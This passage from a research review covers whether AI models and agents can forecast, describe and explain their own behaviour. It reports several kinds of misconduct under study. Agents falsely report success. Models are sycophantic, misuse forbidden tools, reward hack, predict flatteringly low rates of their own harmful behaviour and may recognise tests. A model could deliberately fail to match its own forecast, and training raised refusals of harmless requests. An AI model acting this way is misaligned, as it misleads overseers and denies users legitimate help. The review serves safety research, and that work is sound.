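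Training did not help the agent choose which tasks to attempt. If the agent attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps, it completed about 36% of its attempts before training and 35% to 36% afterwards. The untrained agent could already sort tasks this well within three steps. Training does give an overseer an earlier warning, which matters most when even the first few actions are expensive or hard to undo.

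The overseer's response should also depend on why the forecast is low. If the task is beyond the agent, trying again will probably waste time, and a person or a stronger model should take over. If only this attempt has gone wrong, a fresh start may be enough. The ALFWorld agents' forecasts were better suited to deciding when to hand over a task than when to restart it, because they reflected the task more than the attempt.

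Restarting worked well for the web-search agents, whose final confidence was more informative. Li and colleagues had agents start again whenever their final confidence was below 90%, and told them that the previous answer was probably wrong. Accuracy rose with each retry and, for a similar number of steps, was higher than when agents stopped to reconsider partway through an attempt.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyses when an agent should hand over to a stronger model mid-task. In this analysis, a well-calibrated estimate of whether the agent will succeed limits the extra loss from badly timed handovers, and the most damaging errors are failures the agent is confident it will avoid.

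The overseer can get the forecast from sources other than the agent's own statements. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a simple separate model on how an agent's confidence signals changed over a whole run, and it beat the methods they compared it with on eight sets of tasks. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that predictors using a model's internal activity outperformed that approach and had the best AUROC and Brier scores in all nine settings tested.

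Very simple detectors can beat a capable model at identifying when an agent has wrongly reported success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for attempts in which an agent reported success but had failed. On one large set, a detector based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.83, while no language model judge exceeded 0.65. The judges tended to rely on confident closing remarks instead of checking what the agent had changed.

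## Models describing their tendencies across situations

A detector can flag a false report of success after an attempt has ended. Before releasing a model, a developer also wants to know how often it will make false reports, give in to users or misuse its tools, and in which situations. Asking the model would take much less work than staging all those situations. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models answer such questions accurately, using nine behavioural evaluations and fifteen methods of prediction.

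The evaluations covered demographic bias, academic knowledge, sycophancy, lying under pressure, misuse of tools under pressure, and reward hacking, which here meant choosing an answer for its higher score despite believing it was wrong. In two others, the model played an airline's customer service agent that could break company policy or pass the customer to a human. The last used scenarios in which an agent could blackmail someone or leak secrets. The twelve model entries were six small and mid-sized models and two entries each for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, one with reasoning and one without.

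### Comparing descriptions with measured rates

For the sycophancy test, Blandfort and Pawar used 20 multiple-choice questions from each of 57 academic subjects and measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user insisted on a different one. They also described the situation to the model and asked how many times out of 100 it would change its answer in each subject.

Llama 3.3 70B predicted a 0% rate of giving in to the user's objections for every subject, but it did give in, more often in some subjects than in others. When Llama saw the exact questions and objections, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with its measured rates. The other models' average rates, which don't depend on any answers from Llama, had a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's measured rates.

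These correlations measure whether a forecaster predicts higher rates where the behaviour is more common, but not whether the predicted rates are close to the measured ones. A forecaster that gives the same number everywhere scores zero. Chance affects every measured rate, so even a perfect forecaster would score below 1.

A low score could mean that a model lacks self-knowledge or that there is little about it to know. If every model gives in most often on the same subjects, knowing about models in general is enough. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each model's behaviour was its own. If *r* is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that chance variation allows, the model's own share is

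1 − (*r*/*c*)².

If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, for example, the share is about 0.56. The estimates ranged from about 0.04 for academic knowledge, where models find the same subjects hard, to about 0.97 for breaking airline policy. Self-knowledge could have contributed most on the airline test, but models' self-descriptions correlated at only 0.01 with their behaviour there.

### Whose behaviour the answers describe

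A model can answer accurately without self-knowledge. It might predict that it will give in on obscure legal questions because it expects any AI assistant to do so. To test for this, the researchers asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the behaviour of the model being tested.

| Information given | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged |
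|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the test items helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be due to chance, so the two questions were about equally informative. Averaging several models' answers cancels some of their individual errors, which may explain part of the 0.35. But when Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with one model's behaviour at a time, the answers fitted the answering model's own behaviour (0.27) hardly better than another model's (0.25).

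The average measured behaviour of the other models was the best single predictor of a model's behaviour, at 0.53. Blandfort and Pawar use this average to separate what models have in common from what is particular to one model, and don't treat it as a standard that self-prediction has to meet. After they accounted for the other models' behaviour, a model's own predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with its behaviour. This small remainder could reflect some self-knowledge, or just a reading of the items that the other models' behaviour did not capture.

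Models also gained no special benefit from seeing their own past results. Given some of its own measured rates as examples, a model scored 0.19 at predicting the rest, while a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.28 with the same examples. Claude may have been better at reading data, so the researchers had each of six models make predictions from its own record and from those of the other five. The models did about equally well with both, scoring 0.24 with their own records and 0.25 with the others'.

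Frontier models were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller models. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, their self-descriptions scored 0.02 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. Where frontier models did predict themselves better, they also predicted other models better.

Some frontier models never misbehaved in certain agentic tests, which left no differences between situations to predict. Blandfort and Pawar could not tell whether these models were safer or had recognised that they were being tested. The evaluations were public and may have appeared in the models' training data. That should have made prediction easier, so the poor results are more convincing. In the agentic tests, though, even the "exact items" showed only the start of a long interaction, so poor predictions there may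 partly reflect the difficulty of foreseeing the rest.

### A flattering bias

Models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. Across the six evaluations, the difference was 15 percentage points when models had only a description of the situation and 9 points when they had the exact items. For academic knowledge, where a high rate is flattering, models predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison between models and AI agents in general after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than their tests of hypotheses fixed in advance. Students in the daffodil experiment also overestimated their own generosity by more than they overestimated their peers'.

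The most serious underestimates were in the tool misuse test, where an agent under growing pressure can use either a safe tool or a forbidden one that works equally well. Every model gave the same denial in every situation, and predictions were 42 points too low on average. Describing a test more fully could make the underestimation worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for reward hacking fell from 75% to 0% when the question explained that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

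A model asked what it would do may be stating a policy, such as "I would not", when the researcher wants a frequency. In a follow-up with six models, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly zero. The share fell to 49% when the researchers changed only the subject of the final question to AI agents in general.

Asking the model about AI agents in general, rather than about itself, reduced the average underestimate across all nine evaluations from 19 points to 7. Individual predictions were no more accurate, with an average error in either direction of 27 points for questions about AI agents in general and 25 for questions about the model itself. On reward hacking, predictions were 31 points too high when the question was about AI agents in general, but only 2 points too low when it was about the model itself.

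### Training on a model's own record

Blandfort and Pawar then tried to teach four models about their own tendencies. They measured how often each model answered "yes" to groups of questions about attitudes and behaviour. In each training example, the model saw several questions of one kind and had to predict how many out of 100 similar ones it would answer "yes" to. The right answer was the measured rate, such as 83.

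The models had to predict how much the direction of a question affected their answers, across 40 categories of questions that were not in the training data. Answering "yes" affirms a behaviour in some questions, while answering "no" affirms it in others. A model that tends to say "yes" will seem to affirm the behaviour more often in the first kind. The size of this difference varies from model to model, so knowing how AI assistants generally behave is little help in predicting it.

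All four models predicted their own behaviour better after training. The correlation between Llama's predictions and its measured behaviour rose from 0.46 to at least 0.74, and Gemma 4 31B's rose from 0.76 to at least 0.94.

But training had also changed the behaviour. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 83% of a certain kind of question and learns to predict 83%. If the same training lowers its rate to 60%, the prediction is now 23 points too high. Another round of measurement and training could correct the prediction, but might also change the behaviour again.

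Training shifted the difference Llama was supposed to predict by 27 percentage points, compared with 5 for Gemma. The researchers compared each trained model's predictions with its behaviour before and after training. Because of the shift, the two correlations differed by about 0.20 for Llama, but by less than 0.01 for Gemma. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained Llama partly described its behaviour from before training, while Gemma came close to describing itself correctly after one round.

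A change in behaviour can also make self-knowledge seem to improve when it has not. On the demographic bias test, the correlation between Gemma's descriptions of itself and its actual behaviour rose from zero to 0.41. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more like them. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that may reflect self-knowledge.

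The gains did not extend consistently to sycophancy or academic knowledge. On sycophancy, Gemma's descriptions became more misleading, with the correlation falling from −0.11 to −0.34. Predictions from the exact test items did not consistently improve either.

The researchers also trained three of the models to predict how far they differed from a typical model, so the training covered only each model's individual tendencies. On demographic bias, this increased Gemma's gain to 0.40 but produced no gain for DeepSeek V4 Flash. With only four base models, it is hard to say why some learned more than others.

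### Training on single responses

Blandfort and Pawar also used Binder and colleagues' method to train models to predict properties of single responses, with 30,000 examples for each model. The table compares accuracy on single responses with the correlations for general tendencies, before and after this training.

| Model | Accuracy on single responses | Tendencies, from a description | Tendencies, from exact items |
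|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

Llama's accuracy at predicting its own single responses rose from barely above that of always guessing the most common answer (43.2%) to almost three-quarters, but its descriptions of its general tendencies became hardly more accurate. A developer who tested only single responses could easily overestimate how well the model can describe its own behaviour.

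Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis for why the gains were so narrow. When a model reads a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the reply it is about to give, and training only has to connect that information to the forecast. A rate across many situations may not be represented in that activity, since it emerges only when the model responds many times. Training could then do little more than teach the model to associate a type of question with a number.

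Researchers could test the hypothesis by looking for a model's own rates in its internal activity while it answers. If the rates were there, the model would have the information but not be reporting it. Blandfort and Pawar did not run this test.

### Stated preferences and later behaviour

Some statements that models make about themselves do predict their behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed frontier models at the UK AI Security Institute. They asked each model which it preferred in every possible pair of 72 potential donation recipients. In separate conversations, they asked it to advise a user on which of the two to support.

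Nobody had told the models to act on their preferences, but their preferences and advice produced almost identical rankings, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When allowed to decline to give advice, the models refused more often if the choice involved entities they liked less (0.57 to 0.83).

However, advising someone to support a charity is very similar to saying which charity you prefer. The request for advice also described the decision as subjective, and Slama and colleagues note that this may have given the models permission to use their own preferences.

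The link was much weaker when the models did tasks other than giving advice. In one test, they answered reading questions for a user who would donate any winnings to a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. For the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred. Slama and colleagues found no effect on harder agentic tasks, but they used only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect.

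Later results on effort are mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the donation. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that rankings based on seven models' stated preferences correctly predicted 94% of their other choices between outcomes, but that the preferences did not act as incentives.

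These findings do not contradict Blandfort and Pawar's. Slama and colleagues asked models what they preferred, not how often they would do something, and did not test whether one model's preferences predicted another's advice. If most models like the same charities, a correlation of 0.94 could come largely from shared preferences.

Models can also state more generous preferences than they act on. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the priorities models stated separately with their choices in three games that set private gain against other interests. When not told to play a particular character, the models favoured their own payoff more than their stated concern for others and the environment suggested.

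### Questionnaires and advice

Blandfort and Pawar asked whether a model knows in which situations it behaves a certain way. Questionnaire studies, by contrast, often compare models, for example to check whether those that describe themselves as more cautious also act more cautiously. Earlier questionnaires may have failed because they measured human personality traits, so Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits specific to AI models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers.

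Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers were highly consistent. Contreras grouped the answers into five traits and collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. AI judges rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. On average, the models' descriptions of themselves had a correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings. The human and AI ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with each other, so the raters were not simply disagreeing at random.

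Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between models' descriptions and human ratings. With only 25 models, this correlation could be due to chance, and the descriptions correlated only weakly with how many words a model wrote (0.12).

The models' descriptions of their responsiveness, which includes adapting to the user and engaging with the request, agreed much better with the AI judges (0.53) than with people (0.18). Contreras warns that a developer who checked self-descriptions only against AI judges could think the descriptions were accurate when people would disagree.

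Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the questions more closely to the behaviour. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires into statements about the advice a model would give, then wrote realistic dilemmas to test each one. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but has not checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 told the user to book it, while everyone in the human comparison group preferred to wait.

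Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-descriptions with their advice, using only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, because even a cautious adviser might recommend quick action when the case for it is clear. All 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. That figure depends partly on which dilemmas the researchers chose, and the models had to commit to one option. Stronger evidence of a mismatch is that the models' self-ratings often failed to predict which of them would give more impulsive advice than others.

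Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the way researchers question models affects how large the gap between the models' stated values and choices appears. They criticise the common practice of making models choose between two options.

Whether the model can still see its earlier answers can matter even more. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models what they intended to do in specific tasks, then tested them in either the same conversation or a separate one. They also varied the settings and instructions to see whether a model's behaviour changed along with its stated intentions.

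For sycophancy, the correlation between models' stated intentions and their behaviour was 0.47 when both were measured in the same conversation and −0.07 when they were measured in separate ones. The models stated fairly similar intentions in both cases, but their behaviour in one had no relation to their behaviour in the other. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that having the questionnaire in the conversation influenced the models' behaviour, much as asking people for a prediction can change how they act. A developer who asked about sycophancy and tested for it in the same conversation would therefore overestimate how well the answers predict behaviour elsewhere.

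On a test of whether models reported and revised their confidence reliably, by contrast, the correlation between their stated attitudes and their behaviour fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 when measured in separate conversations. On a test of implicit bias, the correlation was stable but negative (−0.59 and −0.66), so models gave more stereotyped answers when they stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes.

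## Keeping self-descriptions accurate as behaviour changes

When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama to describe its own tendencies, the training also changed those tendencies, so the descriptions were partly out of date by the end. Developers also keep training models for other purposes, and any of that training could make an old description wrong. Measuring the behaviour again after every change would be slow and expensive, so it would be better if a model's descriptions changed along with its behaviour.

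### Describing the effect of a hint

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to describe how its answer would change if a particular part of the prompt were removed. In their main task, the model sees a multiple-choice question with a hint added, such as "Hint: A". If it answers A with the hint and B without it, the correct description is that removing the hint would change its answer to B. If it answers B either way, the correct description is that its answer would not change.

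The researchers ran the original model on both versions of each question and turned the results into labels, one correct description per question. They then trained the model to minimise

*L* = average of [−log *p*(*e* | *q*)] + λ × average of [KL(*p*₀(*y* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*y* | *x*))].

- The description term, before the plus sign, teaches the model to reproduce the labels. Here *q* is the question about removing the hint, *e* is the label, and *p*(*e* | *q*) is the probability that the model gives to that label. The term shrinks as this probability rises.
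- The behaviour term, after the plus sign, holds the model's ordinary answers near the original ones. Here *x* is a multiple-choice question, with or without the hint, and *y* is an answer to it. The KL divergence measures how far the current model's probabilities, *p*, have moved from the original model's, *p*₀. It is zero when they are the same.
- The weight λ sets how much the behaviour term counts. It was 1 in the main experiments, and setting it to 0 removes the term.

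Suppose the original model gives A an 80% chance and B a 20% chance. If training moves these to 75% and 25%, the KL divergence is 0.007, but if it moves them to 50% each, the divergence is 0.19. The behaviour term therefore discourages large changes much more than small ones. Some change in behaviour remained after training.

On questions where the model's behaviour had changed, it described its current behaviour 79% of the time, even though every label in its training had described the old behaviour.

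Guo and colleagues found the same effect on two other tasks. In the first, the model judged whether people telling stories on Reddit had behaved badly, and had to say whether its verdict depended on an instruction placed before the story. When its old and new behaviour differed, it described the new behaviour in 82% of cases. In the second, it had to say whether it would still refuse or answer a request if it had not been told the user's role, such as sex-education teacher, and it described the new behaviour in 63% of the cases where the two differed. When the researchers removed the behaviour term, the model's descriptions fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

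They call the effect introspective coupling but do not claim the model is aware of its own processing. The effect also appeared in four other models, including one with 32 billion parameters.

### Checking for a simpler explanation

Training might have made the model's behaviour easier for anyone to describe. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained a copy of the original Qwen on the trained model's answers and descriptions. The copy described the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the trained model describing itself.

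This comparison also bears on Song and colleagues' objection that a model may predict itself best only because it resembles itself most closely. Here the outsider started as the same model and still did worse. The copy's behaviour also changed during training, and its descriptions matched its new behaviour better than the behaviour in its labels.

The researchers then examined the model's internal activity using pairs of prompts with the same hint but different behaviour. They copied the activity at one point in the network from one prompt to the other and measured how far this shifted the model's answer and its description. Across many points, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the behaviour term and 0.20 in the original model. The training seems to have taught the model to reuse the computation behind its answer when it describes that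 answer. The evidence was less clear for the answer without the hint, where the two shifts were related only when the researchers copied activity in one direction, for reasons they could not explain.

### Noisy, outdated and borrowed labels

Labels go out of date as a model's behaviour changes during training. Guo and colleagues suspected that the model would still learn to describe itself if enough of the labels remained correct. About 86% of the model's behaviour during training still matched its original behaviour with the behaviour term, compared with about 54% without it. A weight of just 0.005 on the term was enough to produce this effect.

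To test the idea directly, they made new labels from the model's current behaviour at every step and deliberately made some of them wrong. The effect appeared when at least 70% of the labels were correct. At 60% or below, the descriptions predicted both the current and the original behaviour poorly. In all these runs, the model's behaviour matched the original only about half the time, so agreement with the labels mattered more than staying close to the original model.

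The 70% figure may not apply elsewhere. Even when only 60% of labels are right, the correct description is still more common than any wrong one, so in principle the model could learn it. For this test, the researchers also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each training adjustment, to five times its usual value. At the usual rate, even very noisy labels did little harm.

Labels from another model also worked, although less well. The researchers replaced some or all of Qwen's labels with labels describing Llama-3.1-8B, while keeping Qwen's behaviour near the original. The two sets of labels agreed on only 53% of questions. When Qwen trained on Llama's labels alone, the accuracy of its descriptions fell from 88% to 69%, but they still fitted its own current behaviour better than they fitted Llama's.

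Surprisingly, the effect persisted at 53% agreement here but collapsed at 60% in the test with deliberate errors. The lower learning rate may partly explain this. The deliberate errors were also random, whereas Llama's labels presumably differed from Qwen's in systematic ways.

Two further results show that the effect depends on more than agreement with the labels. At high learning rates, the model's behaviour moved far from the behaviour in its labels. Its descriptions became less accurate, yet they matched its current behaviour better than its old behaviour by an even wider margin. When the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, the effect disappeared if the set was too small, even though the model's behaviour had changed less. Guo and colleagues do not offer a full explanation.

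### Behaviour learned in other training

A developer would probably train a model to describe its own behaviour while also training it in other skills. Guo and colleagues imitated this with multiple-choice questions about invented subjects, such as how a fictional scheme classifies a fictional crystal. They trained the model to give particular answers to these questions, but used only ordinary questions to train it to describe how a hint would affect its answers.

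The model still described the effect of a hint correctly for 90.5% of the invented questions it had trained on, and for 79.8% of new ones. A model that had not trained on invented questions described this behaviour no better than chance. The new questions had no right answer and the model always followed the hint, so part of the pattern was simple. But the model also had to name the answer it would have given without the hint.

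In four more realistic tests, the researchers mixed in other training material: ordinary chats, warm and empathetic replies (which tend to make a model more sycophantic), web pages, and blunt refusals of harmful requests. Each time, the model's descriptions changed along with its behaviour. A developer might therefore use one fixed set of labels to help notice unplanned changes in behaviour. When the researchers checked two of these models for lost ability, most scores changed by no more than a few points, but one model lost about 5 points on school mathematics and nearly 7 on a test of truthfulness.

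The method needs examples in which the cue changes the model's behaviour. In the refusal task, the change in the prompt rarely led the model to refuse, and the model never learned to report this effect. Each model learned to describe only one kind of cue, so these experiments do not show whether the skill would carry over to another.

### Rewarding agreement

Guo and colleagues adjusted descriptions to match labels and treated changes in behaviour as a side effect to limit. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), a method from an overlapping group at MIT, uses reinforcement learning to reward agreement between descriptions and behaviour. The model states how it handles a type of input, then responds to an input of that type in a separate conversation. A formula or a judging model scores how well the statement fits the response.

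Explanation training uses this score to change the model's statements to fit its behaviour. The score can also be used in behaviour training, which changes the behaviour to fit the statements, somewhat as people may act to match predictions they have made about themselves. A mixed version changes both.

Pres and colleagues began with imaginary coins, because the right description of a biased coin is a single number. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to write sequences of 100 flips for each of 100 named coins, whose chances of heads ranged from 10% to 90%. They also taught it to state the chance of heads for 50 of the coins. For the other 50, it saw only flips, and it learned to produce flips with roughly the right bias but could not say what the bias was.

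They then gave the model explanation training on 40 of those 50 coins. The model proposed several values for a coin's chance of heads, and the training program scored each value against flips that the model itself had produced. For *h* heads and *t* tails, a stated chance *p* scores

[*h* × ln *p* + *t* × ln(1 − *p*)] / (*h* + *t*).

If the model produces 70 heads and 30 tails, stating a 0.7 probability of heads scores −0.61, 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.9 scores −0.76. Under this logarithmic scoring rule, the model scores best by stating the actual frequency of its flips. A further term kept the flips close to what they had been before this training, so the model could not easily raise its score by changing them.

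The researchers measured the match with *R*², which is 1 when every stated chance is exact, 0 when the stated chances are no better than giving the average for every coin, and negative when they are worse. *R*² against the model's own flips rose from −0.23 to 0.65 for the 40 coins, and from 0.24 to 0.64 for the 10 coins left out of the explanation training. Another model, which had learned the true chances of heads for all the coins except these 10, reached 0.62 on them. The first model had apparently learned something general about turning its own behaviour into a number, though ten coins is a small test.

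### Rules about refusing requests

Refusals are harder to score, because there is no formula for checking whether a response follows a rule written in ordinary language. Pres and colleagues asked Llama to state in two or three sentences how it handled a category of requests, such as those involving privacy or stereotypes, and what it would refuse. Llama then responded to requests from that category. Eight "jurors", each the same Llama model instructed to favour or reject a particular ethical outlook, judged whether each response followed the stated rule.

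After explanation training, the researchers gave the model's rules to an outside auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The auditor wrote one group of requests that it predicted the model would refuse and a second group that it predicted the model would answer. Llama refused 36% of the first group before training and 92% afterwards. It answered 99% of the second group.

Gemini also predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the rules. Pres and colleagues calculated the benefit of the rules as

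(accuracy with the rule − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

A value of 1 would mean that the rules removed every error, and a negative value would mean that they made the predictions worse. The benefit was −0.09 before training and 0.81 after. Gemini was correct about 73% of the time without the trained rules, so a benefit of 0.81 means it was correct about 95% of the time with them.

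In a separate run, behaviour training cut the share of harmful requests in a standard test that got a harmful response from 15.0% to 0.5%. But the share of harmless requests the model refused rose from 1% to 10%, which would make it noticeably less useful to users.

The stated rules may have contributed little to this improvement. The researchers also trained a comparison model to give responses that it would endorse, without showing the judge any rule. When Gemini wrote requests based on the comparison model's stated rules, the comparison model behaved as expected slightly more often than the model with behaviour training.

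### How a model can gain agreement

A model that says it refuses any request containing the word "bomb", and does so, is perfectly consistent. The statement is useful to an overseer, but the policy is bad because it blocks harmless questions about history and lets through dangerous requests that avoid the word. High agreement shows that a model's statements match its responses, but the model may still behave badly or state a rule that is uninformative.

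In one of Pres and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a company policy that gives an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects come first. The model wrote the policy both before and after explanation training, but the training changed its stated rule for requests about human control of AI. The new rule was that the model would not explain how to hack credit card systems or describe suicide methods. All eight jurors found the response consistent with this rule, although their instructions were to reject any rule that was irrelevant to the request.

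Rules like this one could also inflate the auditor's 92%. If a rule mentions only extreme harms, the auditor will tend to write requests that almost any model would refuse, even though Pres and colleagues told it to write borderline ones. The 400 borderline requests are better evidence, because Gemini did not base them on the trained rules.

Vague rules can also produce agreement. In early versions of the training, the model often came to give "be safe" as its principle for every kind of request. A judge can read almost any response as following that principle, but an overseer can't use it to predict which requests the model will refuse. Pres and colleagues reduced the problem by asking for specific criteria within separate categories and by choosing jurors with conflicting outlooks, who should disagree more about a vague rule than a precise one.

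A model could also make its self-description accurate by saying that it refuses everything and then doing so, just as a model scored only on its forecasts could predict that it will fail and then fail on purpose. To discourage this, the researchers added a reward for engaging with requests that the model's stated rule did not require it to refuse.

The opposite problem arose with Qwen3-8B, which answered nearly everything from the start. Its jurors almost always agreed, because vague and precise rules both fitted a model that hardly ever refused. The training could not improve the rules much without more requests that Qwen would refuse.

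Behaviour training can raise agreement by making a model more conventional. After this training, Gemini could predict 78.5% of the model's responses to the borderline requests without seeing any rule, up from 73.0%. Seeing the rules lowered its accuracy to about 72%, a benefit of −0.29. The untrained rules had been vague, and Pres and colleagues suggest that training the model to follow them pushed it towards general caution, which an outsider would expect anyway. They also warn that their method may discourage useful behaviour that is hard to put into words.

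### Explaining mistakes found in real conversations

In the cases of hints, coins and refusals, the researchers knew in advance what caused the behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, where the cause was unknown. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model explained a short function called randomNum(max, min) and usually said that randomNum(10, 2) returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. An investigating model tried several changes to the prompt. When it renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1. The names "max" and "min" had apparently misled Gemma.

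Each investigation produced a written explanation and a record of how much each change to the prompt affected the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues used these to train copies of Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Some copies learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a given change would affect their behaviour. Others learned to write out the causes and the supporting experiments.

The yes-or-no training improved both models' performance on new investigations, on prompts from a different source and on planted hints. On the new investigations they were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without any special training.

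The written explanations were less reliable. The researchers gave them to five other models, which tried to predict the effects of changes to the prompt. Explanations from the untrained Qwen models made no difference. Explanations from the trained ones helped the weakest predictors but misled the strongest, because they confidently named specific causes that were often wrong. The strongest predictors could already do well from the conversation alone, so a wrong explanation was more likely to make their predictions worse.

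In the test with planted hints, the smaller trained model, Qwen3-8B, attributed its verdict on a Reddit story to the user's stated opinion 84% of the time when the opinion had changed the verdict, and 82% of the time when it had not. It had learned to give this kind of explanation, but not to distinguish the cases where it was true. The larger model did better, at 61% and 31%.

Karvonen and colleagues think their tests may understate what the models learned. A model's behaviour in a long conversation can have several causes, and an explanation may identify one without mentioning the change a predictor is asked about. In cases with a single clear trigger, the trained models named it more often than the untrained ones. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because the same process produced both the training explanations and the answers for this test.

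### When explanations help a predictor

Other researchers have found self-explanations more helpful, mostly on simpler tasks. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how well someone can predict a model's outputs after seeing its explanations. Hong and Roth (2026) measured it in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using yes-or-no general knowledge questions and models not trained to explain themselves. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. They also helped human participants predict better.

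Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that explanations helped to predict the behaviour of every model they tested, on tasks such as classifying patients from heart disease records. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their own results differed because they studied unusual behaviour and mistakes in open-ended conversations. In Hong and Roth's tests, the stronger judge also benefited, but less than the weaker one, perhaps only because it had less room to improve. Karvonen and colleagues' strongest predictors, however, would have done better without the trained explanations.

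### Training the reasoning itself

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward the reasoning a model writes before its answer when it helps a second model predict the first model's behaviour. In their main setting, they plant a cue in a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one option. The second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning until the prediction is correct, up to ten times. Training then favours reasoning that led to correct predictions and discourages the rest.

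This worked well for planted cues. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the predictor went from detecting 12% of cue-influenced answers to detecting 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Across experiments, a score combining detections and false alarms rose by around 35 points.

The training led models to acknowledge their sycophancy in their reasoning, but it did not teach them to ignore the cues. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a partner's doughnut and adds that they think it wasn't. The trained model reasons that eating it was wrong, says it will adjust its response to fit the user's view, and answers "no".

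The gains were much smaller with more varied changes, such as asking about a different mineral or reversing a question, where predictions improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, the improvement came from more predictable answers and not from better reasoning, much as behaviour training had made Llama easier to predict without its rules. The method also did little for cues that argued against an option, where the combined score rose from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of one. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between planted cues and the more varied changes.

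Karvonen and colleagues trained models to imitate written reports of the investigations, and did not reward reports for helping a predictor. Hase and Potts's reward penalises misleading reasoning, which may be one reason their method did better. But their method gained only a little on varied changes, which suggests that planted cues also make the task much easier.

### Does the model have special knowledge of itself?

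Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer the yes-or-no questions about each other. Each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. By contrast, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had reported that a model generally learned to explain its own computations better than another model could, even when the other model was more capable.

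Both studies compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of models does not explain the conflict. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile. Alternatively, a model may have to learn its general habits before any private knowledge can improve its predictions, and learning those habits takes longer when the questions are varied.

They also tried holding the model's behaviour steady with a penalty much like Guo and colleagues' behaviour term. The penalty kept behaviour steady, but the predictions did not improve, which shows that limiting behavioural change is not enough to make a model better at predicting itself. This result does not contradict introspective coupling, because they reported overall accuracy without separating out the questions on which behaviour had changed.

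### Comparison with cognitive feedback

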